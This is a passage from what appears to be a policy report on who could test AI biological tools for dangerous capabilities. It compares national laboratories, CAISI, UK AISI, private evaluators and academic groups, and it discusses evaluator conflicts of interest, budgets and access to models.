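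OpenAI's earlier tests had used only written questions and answers. The new study would measure whether people could do the work, which is often the harder part. OpenAI gave the example of mass spectrometry, a way of identifying molecules by their mass, where someone can describe the steps correctly and still fail with a real sample.

The published study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), was smaller than planned. It reports results for ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory, and it had no expert group. The researchers also replaced the voice and video model with o1, a reasoning model that participants used through text. Early volunteers had found the voice and video distracting, and the model's instructions often included pressing a red button on machines that had none.

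The researchers randomly assigned five people to use ChatGPT and the internet, and five to use the internet alone. Over about three days, each participant tried to insert a ring of DNA into harmless *E. coli* bacteria, make the bacteria produce proinsulin (which the body turns into insulin), and prepare a sample for mass spectrometry. Those who failed could try again.

| Outcome | ChatGPT and internet | Internet only |
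|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Laboratory confirmed proinsulin | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

These differences could easily be due to chance. Seven of the ten people finished within two attempts. Even if ChatGPT had made no difference, splitting the ten at random would have put at least four of those seven in the ChatGPT group half the time. For the larger gap on the first attempt, the equivalent probability is about 26%. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that the study was too small for statistically significant results. Biologists also helped participants who got stuck, and most of the internet group finished, so the task left little room for AI to show a benefit.

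Los Alamos National Laboratory's summary, *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), was published five months before the paper and was less cautious. It presented the findings as showing ways AI can improve novices' skills for both beneficial and malicious experiments. The results are consistent with that claim but don't establish it.

The Los Alamos study is better evidence of what a national laboratory can contribute. The laboratory had the biologists, equipment, volunteers and ethics board, and paid for the work from its own research fund. OpenAI supplied the models and technical advice. But the paper came out 17 months after the announcement, and by then OpenAI had released several newer models. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that nobody could repeat such a study for every new model. They recommend one or more large studies, possibly run by a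 consortium, to find out exactly where AI helps. Evaluators could then build computer tests around those points and run them on each new model.

Researchers outside government have since run a much larger trial, the study of 153 people described earlier. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) calls it the largest and longest randomised study of its kind in a physical laboratory. The trial found no significant effect overall, but exploratory analyses suggested that AI helped novices get started and progress further. The researchers suspect that existing computer tests overestimate the help novices get, because experts write the questions in technical language that a novice wouldn't use.

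OpenAI also worked with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, on a laboratory test. GPT-5 proposed changes to a method for copying DNA, then revised them after seeing the results. Harmless experiments can therefore be done outside national laboratories, but a start-up would probably struggle to match those laboratories' security for dangerous ones.

### Work at the other national laboratories

Lawrence Livermore, Sandia, Argonne and Pacific Northwest do not appear to have published a comparable study or a test of a biological tool for dangerous capabilities. Livermore's AI testbed is for energy systems. Pacific Northwest says it was one of ten national laboratories to join a federal taskforce on testing AI (PNNL, 2024), but membership doesn't show that it has tested biological tools.

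Several laboratories have relevant skills because they build AI biological tools. Argonne scientists helped create GenSLMs, a family of genome models, and used them to study how the COVID-19 virus evolves. Livermore has used AI and supercomputers to redesign antibodies against the same virus. Los Alamos scientists use machine learning to predict what proteins do, partly to detect threats. People who built these models would know how to run similar ones and where they tend to fail.

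The national laboratories' AI expertise will probably grow. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* describes a formal push by the Trump administration for the laboratories to work with leading AI companies. The push is mainly meant to speed up science, so officials would still have to assign some of the laboratories' AI experts to testing.

### CAISI and UK AISI

The two government institutes differ greatly in size.

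| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | About $10 million | About $80 million |
| Testing record | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | More than 30 models by the end of 2025 |
| Staff | Small; no reliable current public figure | More than 100 technical staff |
| Biology | Other agencies supply much of the expertise | Has a chemical and biological team |

The British budget is an estimate based on ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report that CAISI has about one-eighth as much money as its UK counterpart. The testing records aren't directly comparable because CAISI may evaluate one model several times. Both records mostly cover general-purpose models. Neither institute appears to publish how many biologists it employs.

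CAISI has good access to developers' models. ExecutiveGov reports that it evaluates unreleased models, often with some or all safeguards removed. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that also support testing in classified environments. CAISI therefore has experience running sensitive tests, but little of that work is public and none of it appears to involve a specialised biological tool.

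CAISI's staffing is unstable. In April 2026 the government hired a director and dismissed him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST now also serves as acting director. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. The administration has also renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Frequent changes of leadership make it hard for an evaluator to build a biology programme that takes years.

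Congress may provide more money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee unanimously approved a bill to authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The bill only permits the spending, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the amount insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. The bill also limits how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire, and Obernolte withdrew an amendment to remove that limit.

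### TRAINS and the case for CAISI

The US government combines its expertise mainly through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which CAISI leads. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the taskforce began with experts from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). It had grown to more than ten agencies by May 2026. Members can take part in CAISI's evaluations, so an NIH biologist can help test a model that a company has lent to the Commerce Department.

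The TRAINS taskforce could fill many of CAISI's gaps in biology without a large new organisation. But its members also have other work, and a list of agencies doesn't show how many hours their experts spend on testing. Public descriptions of the taskforce give no example of a completed test of a biological tool.

In a 2025 CSIS report, Georgia Adamson and Gregory Allen base much of their case for CAISI on this arrangement. They argue that CAISI already tests commercial models before release, leads TRAINS and can ask similar institutes abroad for help with open tools. Both the Biden and Trump administrations had also given it a leading role in testing AI for national security risks. NIST's other relevant biological work includes data for predicting what a DNA sequence does and standards for screening DNA orders.

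They would test only the most powerful biological tools, and suggest choosing them by measures such as the amount of computation and data used in training. This would keep the workload small but could miss a small tool trained on unusually dangerous data. They also warn that CAISI narrowed its attention to commercial systems. Depending on how officials define "commercial", that could exclude Evo 2, which a non-profit institute and university researchers helped to build.

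The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security also thinks that very few biological models merit a CAISI evaluation. It wants CAISI to choose those models based on factors such as their training data and how easily they work with other models, and then offer their developers help. It warns against running dozens of costly tests that cover every kind of biological harm. It wants agencies to recruit people who know both biology and AI, a much smaller group than specialists in either field.

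When Adamson and Allen wrote, the administration was proposing to cut $325 million from NIST, nearly 30% of its budget, and reportedly to eliminate almost 500 full-time jobs. They expected CAISI to escape the worst of the cuts but thought it needed more money and staff for its growing list of duties. Congress gave CAISI $10 million for 2026, but that has to cover all its work on AI, including cybersecurity, foreign models and standards, so there can't be much left for biology.

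### Private evaluators

SecureBio probably has the strongest public record of any private group in this field. In April 2026 it had one week to test two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release, with the filters on biological content switched off. It compared them with other leading models and with its scores from human experts. They beat all the expert scores on tests of biological knowledge, and their results on longer practical tasks were strong but less conclusive. SecureBio could finish in a week because it had already written the tests.

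SecureBio can also test at scale. Its BioTIER test checks whether models refuse dangerous requests, and the version described in *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* has 542 prompts. Running them once on 52 models produces more than 28,000 answers, and few organisations could have biologists read them all. To address this problem, RAND built a program that grades answers about laboratory procedures. RAND's *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* reports that the program matched human experts in preliminary tests, although the researchers want a more rigorous check of its accuracy.

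Most of this private work concerns general-purpose models. The exceptions are SecureBio's ABLE tests of protein design and RAND's study of agents, which included two real tools, EVEscape and ESM3. Both organisations therefore have some of the skills a biological sandbox would need, but finding out whether a tool is dangerous takes more than running it successfully.

Other private groups offer more specialised help. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy that Deloitte took over in 2024, red-teamed an early Anthropic model. Anthropic has since used long virology tasks that it developed with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science, a company that does scientific work for the government. Two smaller firms, Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group, have built a biological threat benchmark to give developers a consistent way to measure how their models change. This work has also mainly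 involved chatbots and agents. Much of the consultancies' work is confidential, so outsiders can't easily judge its quality.

The essay *A call for a quantitative report card for AI bioterrorism* says that this kind of red-teaming is expensive and slow, and that models change during it. Private evaluators are therefore fast mainly when they can reuse a test. They would face the same delays as a government if they had to design a new laboratory experiment for each tool.

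A partnership between CAISI and the company Scale AI combines public and private expertise. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the partnership's first product, DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses. The government chose the subject and supplied knowledge of the risks, and Scale supplied experience in building tests. Scale has run DualChem on about 30 leading models. The best answered roughly 67% of the questions correctly, and models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use. A Scale executive said the company could repeat the process in any field the government wanted, but a test for protein or genome models would need a different format that goes beyond written questions.

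### What academic groups know

The people who built a biological tool know which data they used, which inputs it handles badly and which of its scores they trust. Much of this never appears in a paper. An evaluator new to the tool could mishandle its data, as the agents in RAND's study often did, and get a bad result only because the data were in the wrong format. Someone from the group that built the tool would probably notice the error within minutes.

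University scientists can also test tools from other groups. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins carried out the safety evaluation for Evo 2, which Arc Institute and its partners developed. Her colleagues also study which biological capabilities deserve concern. Expertise in both biology and its misuse is unusual, however. An expert in enzyme design, for example, may know nothing about how an attacker would use a protein.

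Academic groups are less suited to continuous testing. Students graduate, grants end, and researchers get more credit for building a new model than for carefully checking an old one. A public or private evaluator could pay a tool's builders for a few days of advice, which would cost far less than learning everything from scratch. But the builders have an interest in a good result, so someone else should interpret the scores.

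### What $10 million a year would buy

The sandbox that Moulange and Rose proposed would cost $10 million a year, about as much as CAISI's entire budget. Dividing that by the number of tools in the Global Risk Index gives a rough estimate of how much the sandbox could spend on testing each one.

| Tools covered | Number | Money per tool |
|---|---|---|
| All tools in the survey | 1,107 | About $9,000 |
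| Tools assessed in detail | 57 | About $175,000 |
| Tools with the highest risk rating | 13 | About $769,000 |

These sums are hard to compare with the cost of a real laboratory study. Romero-Severson and colleagues call such studies expensive and say they could take weeks to months, but give no price. The closest documented figure comes from a different kind of project. CSIS reports that two Canadian scientists recreated the extinct horsepox virus for about $100,000, with a commercial company making the DNA. That sum probably leaves out much of the cost of permanent staff and buildings, and a secure test would cost more. Even so, the figure suggests that $9,000 could not pay for serious laboratory work on a tool.

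Computer tests can be much cheaper. The experts who provided the human baseline for ABC-Bench received at most $7,800 in total, at $200 a task. The salaries of the people who designed the tasks and checked the answers would have cost more.

Suppose that a scientist costs $400,000 a year, including overheads, and that testing one tool takes a year of the scientist's time plus $100,000 for laboratory work. Testing each tool would then cost $500,000, and testing the 13 highest-risk tools would cost $6.5 million. A $10 million budget would have $3.5 million left for computers, security and new tests. Testing all 57 tools would cost $28.5 million, and testing all 1,107 would cost more than $550 million.

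If each test cost twice as much, even the 13 would exceed the budget. The proposed sum is therefore plausible for a short list of tools, especially if staff run computer tests first and use the laboratory only for doubtful cases. It is far too small to test every new tool.

### Pay, clearances and contracts

More funding alone would not quickly give the government enough staff, because ordinary federal salaries stop at just under $200,000 and AI companies often pay skilled researchers several times as much. CSIS warns that this pay gap already makes recruitment difficult. The gap is probably smaller for biologists, many of whom work in universities, but it applies fully to people who combine biology with machine learning.

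National laboratories have more freedom to set pay because the contractors that run most of them do not have to follow the federal pay scale. The same is true of other federally funded research centres. A proposal published by FAS would have the Department of Defense appoint some of these centres to assess the standards used for testing advanced AI, because the current system lacks people with the expertise to catch errors. The centres could pay more than an agency and already have many staff with security clearances, though they can't match what the largest AI companies pay.

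A new employee who needs a top-secret clearance may wait more than six months for it, and a developer can release several new models in that time. An agency can reduce the delay by borrowing cleared people from a national laboratory or giving new staff unclassified work while they wait, but a specialist with a competing job offer may still take the other job.

Contracts with outside groups also take time. CAISI and Scale announced their agreement in February 2025 and published DualChem 20 months later. Negotiation probably explains only part of that, since experts also had to write and check 600 questions. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in one week, but its tests already existed, so the comparison isn't fair. A government could avoid some of the delay when a worrying tool appeared by signing agreements with private and academic specialists in advance. It would still need its own staff to judge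 whether the specialists had done the work well.

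## Whose interests could bias the results?

Every organisation that might test a biological tool has some reason to prefer one result to another. The most familiar conflict of interest is that developers pay some private evaluators and decide whether to work with them again. A government tester doesn't need developers' fees, but the US and British governments also promote, buy and build AI, often with help from the largest AI companies. Experience in other industries suggests ways to reduce private evaluators' conflicts of interest, but political pressure on a government tester is harder to remedy.

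### How a conflict of interest affects a test

A tester has a conflict of interest if it stands to gain or lose from a result regardless of whether the result is right. Even an honest tester has to choose the proxy task, decide how much effort to spend getting the tool to perform well, and judge which scores are worrying. If it hopes to find the tool safe, it may lean slightly that way in each decision without noticing. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites research suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial.

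| Source of bias | Example | Who is most exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | A developer pays for a test and may not rehire a critical evaluator | Private evaluators |
| Future access | An evaluator needs permission to test the developer's next model | Anyone testing closed models |
| Control of the test | A developer limits the time or topics, or can block publication | Anyone testing closed models |
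| Careers and shares | A tester owns shares in the developer or hopes to work there | AI specialists in any organisation |
| Wider mission | An agency tests models made by its research partners | Government bodies and national laboratories |
| Shared field | A scientist judges a tool that close colleagues built | Academic groups |

Outside evaluators usually test leading AI models under confidential contracts negotiated separately with each developer. Brundage and colleagues report that developers can strongly influence when a test happens, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes. Sometimes nobody discloses who the evaluator was. An evaluator whose findings embarrass a developer may lose the chance to test its next model. This pressure exists even when the developer doesn't pay the evaluator, so it can affect a government institute that relies on developers to cooperate voluntarily.

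Career interests are hard to avoid because few people understand both AI and dangerous biology. Many AI specialists own shares in the companies they would have to assess. Former employees of a company that isn't publicly traded may be unable to sell their shares quickly, even if they want to become independent.

Several of these pressures are weaker for biological tools than for chatbots. An evaluator can download many of the tools without asking anyone, and a university group that develops one rarely has the money to pay for a test. But a company with a closed protein-design model could impose the same conditions as a chatbot developer. Testing how well a chatbot developer's latest unreleased agent can operate a biological tool would also require that developer's cooperation.

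A conflict of interest can also make a tool look more dangerous than it is. An organisation that raises money to reduce biological risk, or an agency that wants a larger budget, may benefit from an alarming result.

### What happens when the tested company pays

Developers of leading AI models pay some of the organisations that test those models, and philanthropists fund much of the rest. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits may become a formality if auditors have to compete for contracts from the companies they assess. SecureBio has leading AI companies as clients but has still published worrying results, such as GPT-5.5's high scores on biological knowledge. However, a company may not mind that kind of result, since high scores also make its model look capable.

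Better evidence comes from credit rating, where agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Duflo and colleagues describe two studies from 2011. Griffin and Tang looked at ratings of complex bundles of debt within a single agency. They found that the team monitoring the ratings was more accurate than the business-oriented team that issued them, and that the difference predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

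Duflo and colleagues then tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required certain highly polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who measured their pollution and reported to the regulator. The system already had safeguards. An audit firm could inspect the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

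Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory in the study, cost about 40,000. The researchers concluded that auditors often didn't take all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a reformed system with four changes:

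- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever the audit found.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, without warning the factory.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched these checks more closely earned more.

The other 240 factories still chose and paid their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges took readings at factories in both groups, so the researchers could compare the audits with independent measurements.

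| Share of readings at or below the legal limit | Factory chose and paid the auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | About 85% | About 67% |
| According to independent checks | About 56% | About 62% |
| Difference | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

The false readings clustered just under the limit. For airborne particles, 73% of the readings from auditors hired by the factories were at 75–100% of the limit. Only 19% of the independent readings fell in that range, and 59% were above the limit. The factories' auditors had apparently chosen numbers that would satisfy the regulator without looking suspiciously good.

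Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the reformed one. Incentives were therefore the main problem, and replacing a few dishonest auditors would not have solved it. Factories in the reformed system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn the truth.

The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues also caution that the results may not apply to other industries. Smoke can be measured against a legal limit, but experts still disagree about which score makes a biological tool dangerous. AI evaluators may also care more about their scientific reputation than firms selling cut-price pollution audits do. But the Gujarat auditors misreported despite rules on rotation and bans,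 so a code of conduct alone probably wouldn't prevent bias when a tool's developer chooses and pays the evaluator.

### Donors and scientific colleagues

A charitable grant lets an evaluator test a model without asking the developer for money. RAND paid for part of its study of AI agents this way. But an evaluator that gets most of its income from one foundation depends on that foundation as much as it would on a single large client.

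Donors usually fund biosecurity because they already think the danger is serious. Even if they are right and attach no conditions to their grants, an evaluator that kept finding little danger might struggle to raise money for its next project. A donor could also own shares in an AI company, which would indirectly link the evaluator to a developer it never dealt with. These concerns are plausible, but no experiment like the one in Gujarat has shown how much they affect AI testing.

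Academic evaluators can have conflicts of interest even if no one pays them. The person best qualified to assess a protein-design tool probably designs proteins too. They may later need the tool's developers to review a paper, share data or support a grant application. If the assessment leads to restrictions on that type of tool, the evaluator's work may suffer. A rival of the developers might instead want the tool restricted.

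The protein designers who argued at the January 2025 workshop that a design isn't itself a hazard had a good technical point, but new restrictions would also affect them. Officials need their evidence but should probably not let them set the threshold for concern by themselves.

The Gujarat researchers sensibly had engineering colleges check the private auditors' readings. The colleges knew how to measure pollution, but they belonged to a different class of auditor and could never compete for those factories' business. A government could similarly ask a group that studies viral evolution to check an assessment by protein designers. However, checkers further from the tool's field are more likely to misunderstand how it works.

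### A department that builds AI and tests it

The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress abolished it in 1974 to separate the two roles. Congress gave regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. A biological sandbox at the department would have fewer powers than a nuclear regulator, but it would create a similar conflict of interest because the department is now one of the government's main promoters of AI.

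Much of that promotion comes through the Genesis Mission, which the White House announced in November 2025. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, describes it as an effort led by the Department of Energy to double scientific productivity within a decade with AI. In December 2025, the department signed initial agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*, 2025). One intended use is drug discovery, so the programme will probably produce some biological tools as well as use them.

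The companies' contributions have since grown. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, reports that 11 companies have promised AI tools and computing credits worth $2.4 billion. Nvidia's share is $1 billion, AMD's $500 million and OpenAI's $200 million, and Anthropic and Google are also contributing. The Department of Energy required large teams applying for a $293 million round of grants to have an industry partner. By October 2026 it had chosen 297 projects, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

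The companies have promised $2.4 billion, which is 200 times the yearly cost of Moulange and Rose's whole testing programme. This comparison exaggerates their generosity, because credits cost a company less than their face value and the promises may cover several years. But a department that relies on these companies for a presidential priority has a reason to avoid upsetting them. Its officials also have a reason to want new scientific models released quickly, and some of its scientists might have to test models made by their own research partners.

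None of this shows that the department has weakened a test. The Genesis announcements concern research and don't give the companies any say over safety evaluations. Most developers of biological tools are universities, so the department could often test a tool without risking one of these partnerships. The department also has a reason to be careful, because it would share the blame if a tool it had passed helped cause an outbreak.

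The conflict would be more direct if the department tested its own models. Staff at an Argonne sandbox, for example, could have to evaluate the GenSLMs genome models that their colleagues helped create. The department could reduce this problem by putting the sandbox at a laboratory that doesn't build the tools being tested. It could also put the National Nuclear Security Administration in charge, because that agency has its own leadership and a security mission. But Genesis is also meant to strengthen national security, so the separation wouldn't be complete.

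In its study with Los Alamos, OpenAI didn't fund the people judging its model, which is a good arrangement, but the laboratory's public summary still overstated the results. The overstatement may have been ordinary enthusiasm about new research, but an institution that wants its AI partnerships to look important has little reason to correct it.

### The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab

The British government is creating a lab with an even larger share of company support. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (October 2026) announced £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the two companies could supply two-thirds of the lab's initial resources.

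| Partner | Contribution |
|---|---|
| UK government | £100 million |
| OpenAI | £100 million in computing and model credits, with access to its most capable relevant models |
| Anthropic | Up to £100 million in model credits, model access and technical support |
| Google DeepMind | Research collaboration, and possibly access to its models |
| Basecamp Research | Access to its biological AI models, and technical expertise |

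The lab's announced mission is to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. Company support makes sense for that mission because the lab needs good models and the companies have them. The lab's job is not to test its sponsors' models. UK AISI, which does test advanced models, is a separate organisation.

The lab could have a conflict of interest if the government later asked it to help with testing. It plans to recruit people who understand both AI and biology, whom an evaluator would also need. But they would be judging companies whose models they used every day and whose credits they couldn't spend elsewhere. Basecamp Research also makes biological tools, so the conflict wouldn't be limited to chatbots.

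The lab will be an independent non-profit, and the government wants philanthropists to help fund it. That should give it some freedom from ministers, but it doesn't make the lab independent of OpenAI and Anthropic. The government could prevent most of this problem by leaving all testing of the sponsors' models to UK AISI, and by barring lab staff from leading those tests for some time after they move to AISI.

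### Can a developer trust a government tester?

Government testers also work for political leaders who may be in conflict with the developer. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the military exclude a supplier on security grounds. The company had refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Months of negotiations had failed, and President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had publicly attacked the company.

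The courts have since reached conflicting conclusions. This was possible partly because the Pentagon had made two designations under two different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief.

| | Federal trial court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Decision | Against the government | For the government, by two votes to one |
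| Main reason | The government had punished Anthropic for protected speech | Claude's restrictions could make it unreliable in military operations |

In the San Francisco case, Judge Rita Lin permanently barred the administration from enforcing its measures against Anthropic, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. The measures included a government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order forbidding military contractors to do any business with it. Lin found that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government. The Associated Press' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that the government was expected to fight the ruling.

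The appeals court rejected the claim of retaliation. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make the model unreliable. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

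*Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reported the company's request in October. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises its argument that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

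The government has a serious argument. Military commanders need to know that a system will work when ordered to, and the appeals court accepted that a model which shut down unexpectedly could make an important operation fail. Any customer may decline to buy a product whose terms don't suit it. Elected leaders, unlike private companies, answer to voters for decisions about defence. The dispute was about military purchasing, and neither ruling found that a government evaluator had falsified a safety test or misused its results.

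The dispute still gives developers reason to be cautious about a government sandbox. Testers may receive a model with its safeguards removed and may learn exactly how those safeguards work. A developer could fear that this information would reach other officials who wanted to use the model without restrictions. Moulange and Rose's proposal makes this more likely, because it would pass results to intelligence analysts and coordinate the work with the Department of Defense. They had good reasons for both choices, but a developer would want to know in advance what each agency could see and do.

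A university group may be in a weaker position than Anthropic, which could afford to sue the government in two courts. Many academic developers rely on federal grants, and an official dissatisfied with their cooperation could threaten their next grant. They would also find it much harder than Anthropic to refuse a request for their model.

Using a private evaluator doesn't fully protect a test from political pressure if the evaluator also depends on government work. If the court had not blocked the order against doing business with Anthropic, an evaluator with a military contract might have had to choose between that contract and paid work testing Anthropic's models. RAND, for example, does a large amount of defence research.

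But the dispute hasn't ended all cooperation. Anthropic was among the companies that promised resources to the Genesis Mission in October 2026, seven months after the Pentagon's designation. Federal agencies have different aims, and a developer may trust one while suing another. Whether it trusts a sandbox will depend largely on how well the rules separate that sandbox from the rest of the government.

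### Paying and choosing evaluators differently

The first two changes in Gujarat suggest that someone other than the developer should choose and pay the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues list possible sources of money, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers in high-risk industries, and a levy on the whole AI industry. They think insurers deserve particular attention because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. But they don't recommend any one model yet, since there is little evidence about which would work best for AI.

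Insurance would be a poor fit for most biological tools. A university group that gives its model away may have no insurer, and a pandemic could cost far more than any policy would cover. A common fund makes more sense. Research funders could contribute for the academic tools they support, and companies for their own. The fund's managers would still need protection from the largest contributors, or the conflict of interest would move from the evaluator to the fund.

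Random assignment requires several evaluators who can do the same job. The Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms working in its first year and 34 in its second, but only a few groups can competently test a protein-design or genome model for dangerous capabilities, and fewer could handle classified material. With two or three candidates, random choice would still stop a developer from picking the most lenient one. If only one group understands the tool, it would be better for that group to run the test and someone else to interpret the results.

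Repeating some of the tests may be the easiest part of the Gujarat experiment to copy. If evaluators assessed the 13 tools that the Global Risk Index rated highest, a second team could repeat about three of the assessments to match Gujarat's 20%. Computer tests of open-weight tools would take little effort to repeat because both teams could use the same version. The first team shouldn't know in advance which tools the second will check. Repeat testing would help guard against honest mistakes as well as bias, whether the evaluators are public or private.

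### Independence rules and what they leave out

The most detailed proposals for independent AI testing are in the January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues. Several of its authors work for private evaluators, which would gain business if companies adopted its recommendations, but most of its rules come from established practice in finance and other industries. It recommends that:

- an evaluator's fee never depend on the result;
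- no single client provide so much of an evaluator's income that it threatens the evaluator's independence;
- evaluators keep testing strictly separate from consulting and other services;
- lead auditors own no direct shares in the company they assess, and other team members disclose any they hold;
- people wait for a set period before moving between a developer and an evaluator, in either direction;
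- a public register list evaluators' financial and advisory ties.

Some of these rules overlap with AEF-1, an early standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, whose founding members include RAND and SecureBio. AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose possible conflicts, including financial dependence on a developer. Disclosure takes little effort and lets readers decide how much to trust a result, but it doesn't change the evaluator's incentives. When a biological test is secret, readers who know that a developer paid for it still can't check whether the payment affected it.

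The limit on income would be hard to meet. In other professions, regulators often worry when one client supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. If every client paid the same amount, an evaluator would need at least ten clients to meet a 10% limit, or seven to stay below 15%. Only a few companies make leading general-purpose models, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit. An evaluator could also spread its income more widely by taking on biotechnology companies and government agencies as clients.

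Strict rules on evaluators' work histories could exclude much of the available talent. Brundage and colleagues would let a developer's recent employee do a narrow technical task for an audit, provided someone else led the audit. The same compromise could work for academics who helped build a biological tool. They could explain how to run it and point out errors, while an evaluator with no stake in the tool decided what the scores meant.

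Most national laboratories are already subject to conflict-of-interest rules because they are federally funded research centres. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs US government contracts, requires these centres to act objectively and in the public interest, to be free of organisational conflicts of interest, and to disclose their affairs fully to their sponsoring agency. It also limits how they can use their privileged access to compete with private companies. These rules give developers some protection against a contractor exploiting their secrets.

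The rules do much less about the sponsor's interests. A laboratory's staff can follow all of them and still know that the Department of Energy wants the Genesis Mission to succeed. Full disclosure to the department doesn't help if the pressure comes from the department. The proposals for private evaluators have a similar gap. They call for freedom from political influence, but most of their detail is about money, shares and jobs.

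A tester can reduce both kinds of bias through pre-registration, which Brundage and colleagues recommend. In this practice, borrowed from science, researchers record their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see any results. For a biological tool, the record would include the proxy task, the baseline and the score that should cause concern. If the record had to stay secret, the evaluator could file it with an outside body. An official or a developer could then still object to the result, but could not quietly change the threshold after the test.

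A government sandbox would need further protections. Its staff should not report to officials who run the Genesis Mission or buy AI for the military, and a written agreement should limit how other agencies can use a developer's model and results. Congress could give the head of the testing programme a fixed term, so that person would be less likely to be dismissed over an unwelcome finding. CAISI's rapid changes of director in 2026 show how little job security its leaders have now. A law could strengthen these protections, but a later Congress could repeal it or cut the programme's budget. An agreement with a developer is useful only if a court will enforce it against the government.

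## Who can get access to the tools, publish the findings and act on them?

A good test achieves little if the tester gets the tool too late or nobody has to act on the result. Private evaluators can't demand a tool or stop its release. A government can give itself both powers, but Congress has not given them to any US agency for AI biological tools. The newest federal review of AI models, set up in 2026, focuses on hacking and excludes open-weight models, so it would miss most of the tools a biological sandbox would test.

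### Three ways to get hold of a tool

| Route | Who controls access | What the tester can do about a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement with CAISI | The developer | Tell the developer and other agencies |
| Contract with a private evaluator | The developer | Tell the developer, and publish if the contract allows it |
| Download of an open-weight tool | Nobody | Publish a warning, but not recall the copies |

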